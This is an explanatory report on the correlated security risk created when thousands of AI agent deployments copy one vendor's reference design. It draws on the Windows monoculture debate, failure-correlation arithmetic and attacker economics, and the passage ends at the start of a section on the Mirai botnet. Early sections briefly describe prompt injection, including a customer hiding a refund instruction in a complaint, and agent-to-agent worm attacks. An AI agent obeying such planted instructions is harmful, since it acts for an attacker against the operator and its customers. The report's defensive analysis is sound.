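# Monoculture risk when thousands of deployments copy the same reference agent design

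## What is a reference agent design, and what do its copies share?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and credentials so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Developers rarely have to build one from scratch, because the companies that sell models also publish working examples. A reference design is published code, settings or instructions that show how to build or run an agent, and that other people copy. Each running installation is called a deployment and has its own data, credentials and operator.

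Copying a reference design saves work and can spread good practice, but it also spreads mistakes. If a large share of deployments descend from one design, a single flaw in it can affect most of them. Security researchers call such a population a monoculture, a farming term for planting a single crop. Its failures tend to be correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if each deployment failed independently.

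In a hypothetical case, a vendor publishes a quickstart (a short guide with working code) for a customer-support agent. A thousand firms copy it, including a shoe seller and a van rental company.

### The parts of an agent

An agent works in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome, and then repeats these three steps (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). When a customer asks the shoe shop where her order is, the software around the model sends it her question along with the shop's standing instructions. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs that lookup with the shop's database password and passes the result back to the model, which writes a reply.

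| Part | What it does | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to use tools | One version of the vendor's model, running on the vendor's servers |
| Harness | Assembles the model's context, runs tools, enforces permissions | A few hundred lines of Python |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | A persona, a tone and a list of topics to avoid |
| Tools | Let the model act or fetch data | Order lookup and refunds |
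| Permissions | Limit what the tools may do | Refunds under $50 need no human approval |
| Credentials | Prove to other systems that the agent may enter | A key for the model service and a database password |
| Memory | Keeps information between steps or conversations | A file of past chats |
| Network settings | Control who can reach the agent and what it can reach | A public chat page and a page for administrators |

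Prompt injection is one of two weaknesses that recur in systems like this. An attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) that this works because the model typically receives its operator's instructions together with untrusted text from outside. For example, a customer of the shoe shop could hide an instruction to issue a refund inside a complaint.

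SQL injection is decades older and doesn't require a model. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. If the order-lookup tool inserts the customer's text directly into a query, the database may run part of that text as a command. Such flaws in published software often receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

### The forms a reference design takes

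Besides quickstarts, reference designs take other forms, such as tutorials, which spread the code across a page of explanation. *Customer support agent*, a tutorial from Claude's developer Anthropic, covers three Python files. One contains the prompt, the tool and the model's name, another contains the harness, and the third contains the chat window. The agent, named Eva, is built for a fictional insurer. Its only tool is a placeholder function that returns a quote of $100 a month for any car.

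A demo agent is a finished program. OpenAI's *Customer Service Agents Demo* contains six agents for an imaginary airline, including one that routes each request to a specialist and one that arranges compensation after a delay. OpenAI released it in 2025 under the MIT License. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* reports that this license lets anyone modify the code and deploy it commercially.

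The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its maintainers keep a repository of small example servers that show how to give an agent access to files, web pages or a code repository. They warn in the README, on the repository's front page, that the servers are educational examples and not ready for production. The README also includes a sample configuration for readers to adapt. Two of its four entries, for GitHub and the PostgreSQL database, start servers that the maintainers have archived.

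Some reference designs are closer to configuration than to code. A software development kit (SDK) is a vendor's library for building on its product, and its default settings apply unless the operator changes them. Container and cloud recipes package an agent with the environment it needs, so a firm can start it with little setup. A generated scaffold is starting code written by a command-line tool, as in Agora's *Dynamic Instructions*, where one command produces the project. In some business products, the design is a template. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, reports that customers of the software company HubSpot build agents by filling in fields in a base prompt.

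Publishers give mixed guidance on how to use their reference designs. In *Examples*, Anthropic advises developers to clone the demo whose shape matches their product, but it also describes the demos as being for local development. In the README of its quickstarts, Anthropic calls each one a foundation to build on and customise. A busy developer could reasonably read either document as permission to ship.

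### What copiers change and what they leave alone

The shoe shop has to edit its copy to add its own name, product facts and a connection to its orders, or the agent is useless. IBM's *Customizing the welcome message and starter prompts* also suggests matching the greeting to the organisation's voice, and OpenAI invites users of the airline demo to change its prompts, guardrails and tools.

Developers tend to give the rest little attention because it works without it. In Anthropic's tutorial, the harness file contains almost nothing about insurance, so a shoe shop could reuse it nearly word for word. The shop would then inherit two quirks. If the model service returns an error, the customer sees the raw error text. The code also runs only the last tool request in any reply, so if a customer asks about two cars and the model requests both quotes at once, the code never runs the first request.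 Neither quirk matters much in a tutorial. Anthropic also recommends extra protections, such as screening for misuse and stripping out personal data, but the sample code does not include them, so somebody who copies only the code does not get them.

Evidence on what copiers do in practice is limited. The most direct comes from *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from agent to agent. It surveyed configuration files for one agent framework, including 36 backups of configurations that users had run and 14 active deployments. None of the 50 restricted which commands the agent could execute or ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains damage. Yet 29 of the 36 backups required authentication at the gateway, the agent's entry point, so those operators had thought about security but still left the agent itself unrestricted. The sample is small, and people who let their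 configuration files become public may be less careful than most, so these results should not be generalized to all deployments.

Part of the explanation is that platforms and their customers each expect the other to add safeguards. Eykholt and colleagues tested a commercial platform for designing agents and found that it ran users' Python code without restriction. The platform was a development playground, and its security rested on the assumption that users would add safeguards before production. Staufer and colleagues found a similar division of labour among business platforms, which generally offer guardrails as optional modules. They describe the deployed agent as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the customer fully sees what the other contributed.

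### Four things that deployments can share

Copies of the support agent may share a hosted service, code, settings and a model. These fail in different ways, and a firm can share one without the others.

If all 1,000 agents use a model hosted on the vendor's servers, an outage there stops them all at once. The failure is obvious, requires no attacker, and ends when the vendor restores the service. A developer can copy this dependence without giving it much thought, because the starter agent in Agora's recipe uses a model service that Agora manages unless the developer supplies another. Agents that are not copies of one another often share the dependence too. Almost all of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which exposes them to the same outages, price changes and declines in safety. Nine of the 30 let the user choose between providers,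 which reduces the problem for customers who have a second provider ready.

A flaw in shared code, by contrast, can harm each firm at a different time. Suppose the quickstart's order-lookup tool has an SQL injection flaw, as real reference code for agent tools has had. The flaw may do no harm for a year after the firms copy it, until someone sends the shoe shop a crafted message and reads its customer records. The van-hire firm has the same flaw, but someone has to exploit it there separately. An attacker with a script might get through hundreds of firms in an afternoon, or might never bother, so the losses could come all at once or over years. Each of the 1,000 firms also has to fix its own copy.

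Shared settings can be unsafe even when the code is sound. For example, a quickstart might make the administrators' page reachable from anywhere on the internet without a password, because that is convenient for someone trying it out on a laptop. Every firm that keeps the default is then exposed from its first day online, and attackers can search for these firms because the exposure is visible from outside. The fix may only require changing one line, but a firm has to know the line is there.

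A weakness in the model also affects systems that don't copy the reference design. If the model tends to obey instructions hidden in forwarded emails, the 1,000 firms share that problem with a competitor that wrote its own harness but calls the same model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this risk for general-purpose models used across healthcare, finance and education, where a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Switching models may help less than one would hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

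Firms can share a model without sharing a hosted service, but the two are easy to confuse because most firms get both from one supplier. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines keeps working through the vendor's outage but still has the model's weaknesses. Likewise, a firm that swaps the model but keeps the quickstart's order-lookup tool still has the SQL injection flaw.

### Forks and dependencies

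How a firm gets fixes depends on how it adopted the code. A fork is a separate copy of a code repository, so it gets later fixes only if someone merges them. A dependency is outside code that a system loads as a package, so the firm can get fixes by updating the package from its publisher.

Forking a repository on GitHub now takes a single click, but maintaining the fork is hard. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) looked for publicly known flaws that had been fixed in at least one related repository but remained in forks. It found many that would be easy to fix but remained because the forked projects lacked people to fix them. Some of these flaws pose no danger to the fork that contains them. One maintainer of a Linux kernel fork pointed out that flaws specific to x86 processors did not affect his project, even though it contained the faulty code, because it targets a different processor.

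Forks can miss warnings as well as fixes. One public copy of the MCP example servers, *Model Context Protocol servers*, has an older introduction without the maintainers' statement about production use.

Most quickstarts have firms install some code as a package and paste in the rest. A firm that follows Anthropic's tutorial installs Anthropic's library as a package and pastes the harness into its own file. Anthropic can fix a flaw in the library by publishing a new version for the firm to install, but correcting the harness on the web page doesn't fix copies that firms have already pasted. Pasted code is also harder to trace than a fork, because GitHub records which repositories are forks of which but doesn't record pasting. A CVE may not help either, because many security scanners compare a firm's list of packages with the CVE catalogue, and code pasted into the firm's own file isn't on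 that list.

Dependencies carry risks too, because the update channel that delivers a repair to every user can deliver a new flaw to all of them. Firms that pin their packages to one version to avoid unexpected changes also stop receiving repairs automatically.

### Many organisations, or many agents in one

Writing about agents also uses "monoculture" for several similar agents inside a single organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs. In the report's hypothetical example, a company uses five agents to catch financial fraud, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss it,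 and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. The fraud continues until human auditors spot it.

The harm in that story is lost redundancy, because the company believed it had five independent checks but had something closer to one. The 1,000 firms with the support agent never used each other as a check, so they have no such redundancy to lose. Their problem is that the same flaw exists in many places and nobody has a list of them. The company with five fraud agents can look up which model each one runs and replace two of them, but the shoe shop cannot find out how many other firms started from the same quickstart.

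The institute's follow-up, by Reid and colleagues, is closer to the case of the 1,000 firms. They observe that when many agents run from a single specification, one flaw can repeat identically in all of them. They also note that in open environments, where no one party governs all the agents, no deployer can observe how widely others rely on the same models. Their definition of model monoculture covers a shared base model, training heritage or prompt, but leaves out the harness code and network settings that a quickstart also copies.

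A firm can have both problems. Suppose the shoe shop uses one copy of the support agent to handle refund requests and a second copy to approve them. A message that fools the first will probably fool the second, and it may well fool the van-hire firm's agent too.

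## Why does sharing a design change the risk?

If the shoe shop had written its support agent from scratch, the agent would still have had flaws, perhaps worse ones. Because the shop copied a shared design, its agent has the same flaws as those of 999 other firms. Security specialists argued about how much shared flaws matter in the early 2000s, when nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows. Some of their reasoning applies well to copied agents, but the step that worried them most applies poorly.

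### The case against Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Windows endangered society because almost everyone ran it. The seven specialists published the report through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft for years, and much of it concerns Microsoft's business conduct. Their reasoning about uniform systems doesn't depend on that part.

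1. Most computers run the same system. By one estimate, Windows had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002.

2. These computers therefore share the system's flaws, and many flaws stay open after Microsoft has fixed them. In 2003 Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days. Many home users didn't understand the patches, and operators of critical systems didn't dare to install them without long testing.

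3. Because the targets are alike, an attacker can automate the attack. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, hardly has to guess what it will find on the next one. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five flaws, so a machine that lacked a single fix was open to it.

4. Each infected machine attacks others, and the outbreak feeds itself. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure. The Slammer worm spread this way when the patch against it was already six months old.

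Identical spare machines do not protect against a cascade. A second server protects a company against a worn-out disk because two disks rarely fail at the same time, but a worm that can enter one server can also enter an identical one. Geer and colleagues concluded that the only protection was to run different kinds of system. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a government or a critical industry.

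### Objections, and a choice

Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, replied that there was no monoculture because Windows machines differ in their patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software, so no single attack works on all of them. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, answered that the machines needn't be identical. A population becomes a monoculture when the share with a common weakness passes a critical threshold, and people may notice the threshold only after they have crossed it. This definition suits agents better than Ranum's, since the shoe shop and the van-hire firm have different prompts and products but may still share a flaw in their order-lookup tool.

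By 2010 Schneier, one of the seven authors, had moved some way towards Ranum's view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still thought monocultures dangerous, but he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or 1% at most. He attributed this low rate to local differences of the kind Ranum had listed and to how quickly defenders produce and distribute patches.

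Schneier also thought that he and his co-authors had understated the drawbacks of variety. A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs people who know both, and one system secured by experts is safer than two run by administrators who are expert in neither. The company can also choose from only two or three operating systems, compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and Schneier judged two to be hardly better than one. A second system may even make a single network less safe, because an attacker can get in through whichever is weaker.

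Others had doubted the numbers earlier. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, went further in a public debate with Geer. He observed that Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still had a measurable effect on the whole network (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). On that reasoning, useful diversity would require millions of different systems.

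These objections are weaker for agent designs than for operating systems. Only a handful of companies can write an operating system, but a support agent's harness is short enough that ten or even a hundred independent versions are quite possible. Charney's point depends on the flood of traffic a worm sends out, and a thief reading the shoe shop's customer records produces no such flood.

The cost objection mostly concerns variety inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a company that runs several agents, where building them on different models takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. But the thousand firms could each run a single design and still differ from one another. Readers made this point in the comments on *Software Monoculture*, the copy of Schneier's essay on his blog. One suggested that the right comparison was a country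 in which half the companies use a different system, so that half the country keeps working when the other half fails. Variety between firms would still take more work, because ten designs need ten sets of reviewers, and a vendor's quickstart may have had more review than anything a shoe shop could write or commission.

In 2005, Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that an organisation can either embrace monoculture, because identical systems allow consistent risk management, or avoid it, to survive an attack that takes down everything of one kind. The argument for embracing it is control. If one team manages identical machines, it can test a fix once and install it everywhere.

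Firms that copy a quickstart get the uniformity, but no team manages the thousand agents. The firms can follow Geer's first path only for the parts they install as a package and keep up to date.

### How well the argument fits copied agents

The uniformity is real but hard to measure. Sales figures showed how widely Windows was used, but copying a quickstart leaves no record, so nobody can say whether a particular design has 2% of the market or 40%. The concentration of models is better documented. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. This supports a worry about shared models, but it doesn't establish that the deployments share harness code or network settings.

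The claim about shared flaws that stay open applies to copied agents with little change. Copied agents are worse off in one respect, because the owner of a copied harness may never learn that a fix exists, whereas a Windows user who ignored a patch had at least received it.

Automated attack also carries over, and it is becoming easier. Trout and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unveiled in April 2026 that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. With tools like this, attackers need less skill and time to use a published quickstart to build a working attack on its copies.

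The comparison with Slammer is weakest on cascading failure. Slammer spread because each infected machine could reach the next, but the shoe shop's agent has no reason to contact the van-hire firm's agent. An attacker who wants to compromise both has to send each of them a message. One script can send all the messages, so the losses can still be correlated, but the compromise doesn't spread from agent to agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models the two mechanisms separately for this reason. In its model, a common shock strikes every agent that shares the faulty component, whether or not the agents communicate. Contagion takes off only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, and below one it dies out. At an average of two, an outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches about 80% of the population.

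Agents that read one another's messages could meet that condition, and *AgentWorm* studies attacks of this type. A customer-support agent that talks only to customers probably doesn't meet it. For most copies of a quickstart, then, the 2003 argument applies in its points about the common flaw and the automated attack, while the cascade applies only in special cases.

### The same average with larger swings

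Suppose there are 1,000 deployments and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The expected number of failures is 10 a year, whether the deployments are all different or all the same. Sharing a design, and therefore its flaws, changes how far a given year is likely to fall from that average.

The usual measure of this spread is the variance, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance from the average. For deployments that all have the same chance of failing and the same correlation with one another, the variance of the yearly number of failures is

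Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

Here N is the number of deployments and p is the chance that any one of them fails, so Np is the expected number of failures. Each deployment contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and if the deployments fail independently, the total variance is N times that. The part in square brackets adjusts for failures that happen together. In it, r is the correlation between any two deployments, which is 0 if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and 1 if they always fail together. Each deployment can be correlated with N − 1 others, so even a small r can have a large effect when N is large.

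With 1,000 deployments and a 1% chance of failure, Np(1 − p) is 9.9. If the deployments are independent, r is 0, the bracket equals 1, and the standard deviation is the square root of 9.9, or about 3. Nearly every year has between 4 and 16 failures. If the deployments always fail together, r is 1, the bracket equals 1,000, and the standard deviation is about 99. There are then no failures in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 deployments fail in the remaining year.

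Between these two cases, even a small correlation has a surprisingly large effect. With a correlation of 0.05, if the shoe shop's agent fails, the chance that the van-hire firm's agent fails in the same year is about 6% instead of 1%. The bracket is now almost 51, and the standard deviation is about 22, seven times what it was under independence. One pattern that produces this correlation is 99 years with about 8 failures each, followed by a year with about 231. Somebody who had watched the first 20 or 30 years would probably see nothing unusual.

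Adding more deployments doesn't remove the risk created by a shared design. At a correlation of 0.05, the share of deployments that fail each year is about as variable for a thousand agents as for 20 independent ones, and a million agents would be much the same. Nagaraj and Lee found a similar floor in a simulation, also with illustrative numbers. An operator with a single agent would need $2,245 to cover losses in 99 cases out of 100. With 256 independent agents, the figure fell to $153 per agent, because good luck in some places offset bad luck in others. With 256 agents on one shared model, it fell only to $782 per agent.

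Nobody knows the right value of the correlation r for copies of an agent design. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) explain in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* that estimating a correlation takes even more data than estimating an average, and data on cyberattack losses are scarce. Their example has 200 equal risks, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is $40 million at any correlation, but at a correlation of 0.30, a total of $100 million becomes a realistic possibility. This is why insurers worry about claims that accumulate from one cause.

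### Ten designs instead of one

Now suppose the 1,000 firms had copied ten different quickstarts, with 100 firms on each. Assume for simplicity that all copies of a quickstart fail together, that each quickstart has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and that the quickstarts fail independently of one another. The chance that none fails in a year is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6%.

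If 1,000 firms are split evenly among ten designs, years with a failure come almost ten times as often as they would with a single design, but each failing design takes down 100 firms instead of all 1,000. The average is still 10 firm failures a year.

| How the 1,000 firms are divided | Chance of any failure in a year | Firms hit when one design fails | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 1% | 1,000 | 99 |
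| Two designs | 2% | 500 | 70 |
| Ten designs | 9.6% | 100 | 31 |
| 1,000 designs | Almost 100% | 1 | 3 |

The row for two designs gives some support to Schneier's remark that two is little better than one. A second design halves the number of firms hit when one design fails but reduces the standard deviation by less than a third.

Assuming that the ten designs fail independently is probably too optimistic. Ten quickstarts from ten vendors may all call the same model, and even different models can fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that programs written by different models also fail the same tests more often than chance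 would predict. If the failures of any two designs had a correlation of 0.3, the ten designs would spread the risk only about as well as three independent ones.

Whether ten designs are better than one depends on whose risk is being considered. The shoe shop has a 1% chance of failure either way, so it gains nothing by choosing a rarer quickstart. It may reasonably prefer the popular one, which more people have examined. This is a reason to doubt that firms will choose different designs on their own.

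People who depend on the whole group have more reason to want the split. Shoppers can go elsewhere if a tenth of the shops are down, but not if all of them are. A security company that can help 100 victims in a week would be overwhelmed by 1,000. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms could probably pay 100 claims at once but might go bankrupt paying 1,000. In each case the harm grows faster than the number of failures, so ten separate incidents that each hit 100 firms do less harm in total than one that hits all 1,000.

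The preference reverses for anyone whom a single failure would ruin. If a supplier has given the same secret price list to firms on all ten designs, the secret is out as soon as one design fails, so the supplier's yearly risk is 9.6% under the split and 1% under the monoculture. A company that ran all ten designs on one internal network would be in the same position, and this is where Schneier's warning about the weakest component applies. In a related calculation, Geer found in 2005 that a company with 5,000 users, where an infection of one can spread to the rest, has an even chance of being infected when the risk to each user is only about 1 in 7,200.

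If harm is simply proportional to the number of failures, and nobody minds whether they come together, the two arrangements are equally bad.

### Why the average can rise too

All of this arithmetic uses a 1% chance of failure, no matter how many firms copy the design. That is reasonable for accidents, such as an update that breaks every copy. But an attacker chooses what to attack, and a popular design offers more victims for the same work.

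A shared design can make an attack profitable by spreading its cost over more victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, from targeted attacks, which take fresh effort for each victim. Finding an SQL injection flaw in a quickstart and writing a script to exploit it is close to the scalable kind. Suppose the work costs $50,000 and each victim yields $100, so the attacker breaks even at 500 copies. If 1,000 copies share one design, the attack brings in $100,000, for a profit of $50,000. If those copies are split evenly among ten designs, an attack on any one design brings in $10,000 and loses $40,000.

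A criminal who does this calculation would attack the single design but none of the ten smaller ones. Diversity then prevents losses, whereas in the earlier calculation it only spread them out. Even two designs would be enough in this example, because an attack on 500 copies would only break even. Schneier's judgement about two alternatives can therefore be right about accidents but wrong about profit-seeking attackers when the population is near the break-even point.

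The attacker needs more copies to break even if the attack fails on some of them. If only half are reachable and still have the flaw, the attacker needs 1,000. The Storm worm infected at most 1% of its possible victims, and at that rate the attacker would need at least 50,000. Local differences at some firms can therefore protect firms that have none, since nobody builds an attack that they expect to lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) offers this as the reason most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security. Many attacks that would succeed against some users never take place because they would not be profitable on average.

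Diversity no longer makes attacks unprofitable once they become cheap enough. If an AI model cuts the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw from $50,000 to $5,000, the break-even point falls to 50 copies. Attacking each of the ten designs then yields a profit of $5,000, and a criminal with enough time will attack them all. Diversity still helps a little, because ten attacks cost more than one.

Attackers also compare targets. Adam O'Donnell, a security engineer, used game theory in 2008 to estimate when criminals would turn from Windows PCs to Apple's Macs. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* gives his answer as a Mac market share of about 16%, if antivirus software catches around 80% of attacks on PCs. As a rough calculation, if Macs have no protection and a fifth of attacks on PCs get through, the two targets are equally rewarding when Macs make up a sixth of all machines.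 Like the Mac, a rare agent design escapes attention while the popular design is easy to attack, and may lose that advantage as the popular one becomes harder to attack.

Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who can strike either a component that many agents share or a single isolated target. Their formula gives the number of agents above which the shared component is the better choice. This threshold rises with the cost of breaking the component, the expected penalty for being caught, and the profit available elsewhere. In the example above, an attacker who could make $20,000 from some other crime would target the quickstart only if it had at least 700 copies.

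Another model lets the attacker choose how much effort to invest. The chance of an attack then rises in proportion to the number of agents until an attack is certain. Below that point, doubling the number of copies doubles both the chance of an attack and the number of victims, so expected losses quadruple. The exact relationship depends on illustrative assumptions about the cost of effort, but any attacker who responds to reward would plausibly be more likely to attack as the number of copies grows.

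Some attackers don't care about profit. A government that wants to disrupt another country's commerce may spend $50,000 to damage 100 firms. Nagaraj and Lee argue that such attackers account for the worst cases, and that past incidents, mostly the work of ordinary criminals, are a poor guide to them.

### Detection, patching and unequal stakes

These sums treat each year as a single draw, but real attacks take time. An attack on 1,000 firms is more likely to be noticed than an attack on 100, and the other firms can learn from the first victim. This is an advantage of sharing a design, but only for firms that know they share it. If the shoe shop discovers a theft and reports the flaw in its order-lookup tool, the van-hire firm can use the warning only if it recognises its own code in the report. Quiet attacks may give no warning. In 2004 Geer considered fast worms like Slammer a nuisance and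 was more afraid of slow infections without symptoms.

Patching reduces the number of targets while the attacker is still at work. Geer cited a finding by the security company Qualys that the number of unpatched systems halves over each fixed period. If that period is 30 days and all 1,000 firms learn of the fix on the same day, 500 vulnerable copies remain after a month, and the $50,000 attack is no longer profitable. An attacker who needs six weeks to build it has no reason to start. But if 600 of the firms pasted the code and never hear about the fix, the number of vulnerable copies never falls below 600, and the attack remains profitable as long as those firms keep running the code, however quickly the other 400 patch.

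The sums also weight every deployment equally. Suppose a failure costs 990 of the firms $1,000 each and the other ten $1 million each, because those ten handle payments or medical records. If everything fails at once, the ten firms bear 91% of the loss. Whether those ten share a design then matters much more than how many of the other 990 do. The ten are also the most likely to attract an attacker who picks a victim and tailors the attack. Böhme and colleagues caution that probabilities describe such attackers less well than they describe opportunists who attack indiscriminately.

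*The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) also argues that whether uniformity is acceptable depends on the stakes. Rosenzweig is a security consultant who discloses that he has clients with interests in the subject. He thinks most companies choose uniform systems because they cost less, and that for many of them the savings outweigh the risk. He makes an exception for the government systems behind national defence, where he would pay for a second supplier.

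## How have copied examples and unsafe defaults failed before?

The calculations above use invented probabilities, but there is some real data from older software on how far a copied flaw or an unsafe setting can spread and how long it can last. An agent quickstart also consists of code that people paste and settings that apply until somebody changes them, although none of these older systems was an agent.

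### Flaws pasted from tutorials

Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, searched Google for tutorials as a beginner would. They ran six queries, such as "mysql tutorial" and "php search form", about common tasks in PHP, a language widely used for websites, and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six had an SQL injection flaw, like the one in the support agent's order-lookup tool. The other three had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets text from one visitor run as a program in another visitor's browser.

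Next, the researchers looked for the same code in 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub. An exact text search would have missed many copies, because people who paste code often rename the variables. So the researchers reduced each flawed snippet to a template that kept its structure and ignored its names and wording. For example, a template might match any code that stores a value in a variable and then passes that variable to a function. Software listed every match, and they checked the results by hand.

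The researchers found 820 matches, 117 of which were vulnerable. They also grouped the projects by GitHub stars, which users give to projects that interest them.

| Stars | Projects | Matches | Vulnerable matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 42,064 | 269 | 80 |
| 4 to 9 | 16,037 | 528 | 35 |
| 10 or more | 6,314 | 23 | 2 |

Matches in the least-known projects were the most likely to be vulnerable. Unruh and colleagues attribute this to the better-known projects' use of newer database interfaces that resist simple SQL injection. But the middle and least-known groups each had about two vulnerable matches per thousand projects, and only the best-known group had clearly fewer.

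A match is weak evidence of copying. Most of the matching passages were shorter than ten lines, and a programmer who doesn't know the danger could easily put a visitor's input straight into a query without having read a tutorial. One template, made from a tutorial's SQL injection flaw, matched code with a different flaw, which let a visitor choose which file the program opened. That code had the same structure as the tutorial's but probably wasn't copied from it.

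The evidence of copying is much stronger for eight of the 117 flaws, which were replicas of code from one popular SQL tutorial and appeared in eight different applications. The other 109 may or may not be copies. The true number of copies could be higher than eight, because the search covered only public code in one language and missed any copy in which the programmer had inserted a statement between the tutorial's own.

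Still, eight is a small number among 64,415 projects. All eight were in the least-known group, and some of those projects may never have run on a live website. The study is good evidence that people copy flaws from tutorials, but it can't show how often they do.

### A sample key in Sitecore's guides

Sitecore sells software for managing websites. Its deployment guides from 2017 and earlier included a sample machine key, and some customers used that key on their live sites.

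A machine key protects data that a website sends to its visitors and later receives back. Sites built with ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, can keep track of a page between clicks by storing data called ViewState in a hidden field on the page. The visitor's browser returns this data with the next request. A visitor could alter it first, so the server uses its key to compute a short code from the data and sends the code with it. When the data comes back, the server repeats the computation and rejects the data if the codes don't match. A second key can encrypt the data so that visitors can't read it.

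This check proves only that whoever produced the data had the key, which identifies the site's own server only if the key is secret. If the key is in a public guide, anyone who has read the guide can produce data that the server will accept as its own. ASP.NET does more than read the data, so forged ViewState can make the server run an attacker's program.

Joven, Fleischer and colleagues at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describe such an attack in *ViewState Deserialization Zero-Day Vulnerability in Sitecore Products (CVE-2025-53690)* (2025). Mandiant discovered that an intruder had used the sample key to break into a Sitecore customer's server. The account was published on 3 September 2025, about eight years after the last of the guides that contained the key. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack. Federal agencies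 had until 25 September to fix it, according to The Record's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Sitecore zero-day following hacking reports*. Sitecore told Mandiant that it had notified the affected customers and that updated deployments generate a unique key automatically.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. CyberScoop's *Sitecore zero-day vulnerability springs up from exposed machine key* reports that the number of compromised or exposed organisations is unknown, and Joven and colleagues describe one intrusion, which they interrupted. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a copied example can stay dangerous than of how much damage it does.

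The flaw received a CVE even though it lies in the sample key that customers copied, not in Sitecore's code. MITRE's entry, *CVE-2025-53690* (2025), describes the vulnerable customers as those who followed the deployment instructions and used the sample key. It lists versions up to 9.0 as affected, but CyberScoop reports that Sitecore warned any version may be affected if it runs on several servers with a fixed, customer-managed key. A scanner that checks only version numbers could therefore wrongly flag an old installation that has its own key and miss a newer one that still uses the sample.

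### Three thousand published keys

Sitecore's sample was one of many. In February 2025, seven months before the Mandiant report, Microsoft reported finding more than 3,000 machine keys in public places such as documentation and code repositories. An attacker had used one of them in December 2024 to run malicious code on a server. Microsoft considered these public keys potentially more dangerous than stolen ones, which criminals often have to buy, because the public keys are available in several repositories and developers may have copied them into their own code unchanged. The count does not show how many websites use each key.

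ASP.NET's default is safe because it generates its own key if nobody supplies one. The problem arises when a website runs on several servers. A page sent by one server may come back to another, so all of them need the same key, and somebody has to write it into their configuration. A guide to this procedure has to show where the key goes, and the easiest way is to print an example key. Microsoft advised operators who had set a fixed key on a single server, which doesn't need one, to delete the setting and return to the automatic key.

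At least one of the published keys came from Microsoft itself. In *RudePanda owns IIS servers like it’s 2003*, the security company HarfangLab describes its investigation of break-ins from August and September 2025. The servers it examined used example keys from a Microsoft help page that was already public in 2003. According to the page, several items in the example, including the keys, "must be identical (unless otherwise noted)". HarfangLab suspects many people took this literally. Others then repeated the snippet on programming forums, including Stack Overflow, so a developer could copy the keys without seeing Microsoft's page.

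*Paying the TOLL*, by Bitam and Chan of the security company Elastic, describes the same operation and counts 571 infected servers across all industries. The attackers used the servers to push dubious websites up Google's search results. Bitam and Chan say the attackers got in using copied keys, but the researchers counted the servers by scanning the internet for infections, which doesn't reveal the key that each server used.

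### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

In 2016 many internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers accepted logins over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a machine remotely. They came with a factory username and password, often the same for every unit of a model. A malicious program called Mirai exploited this by contacting random internet addresses and trying ten logins from a list of 62 on each device that answered. When one worked, the attackers' server installed Mirai on the device, which then searched for others to infect.

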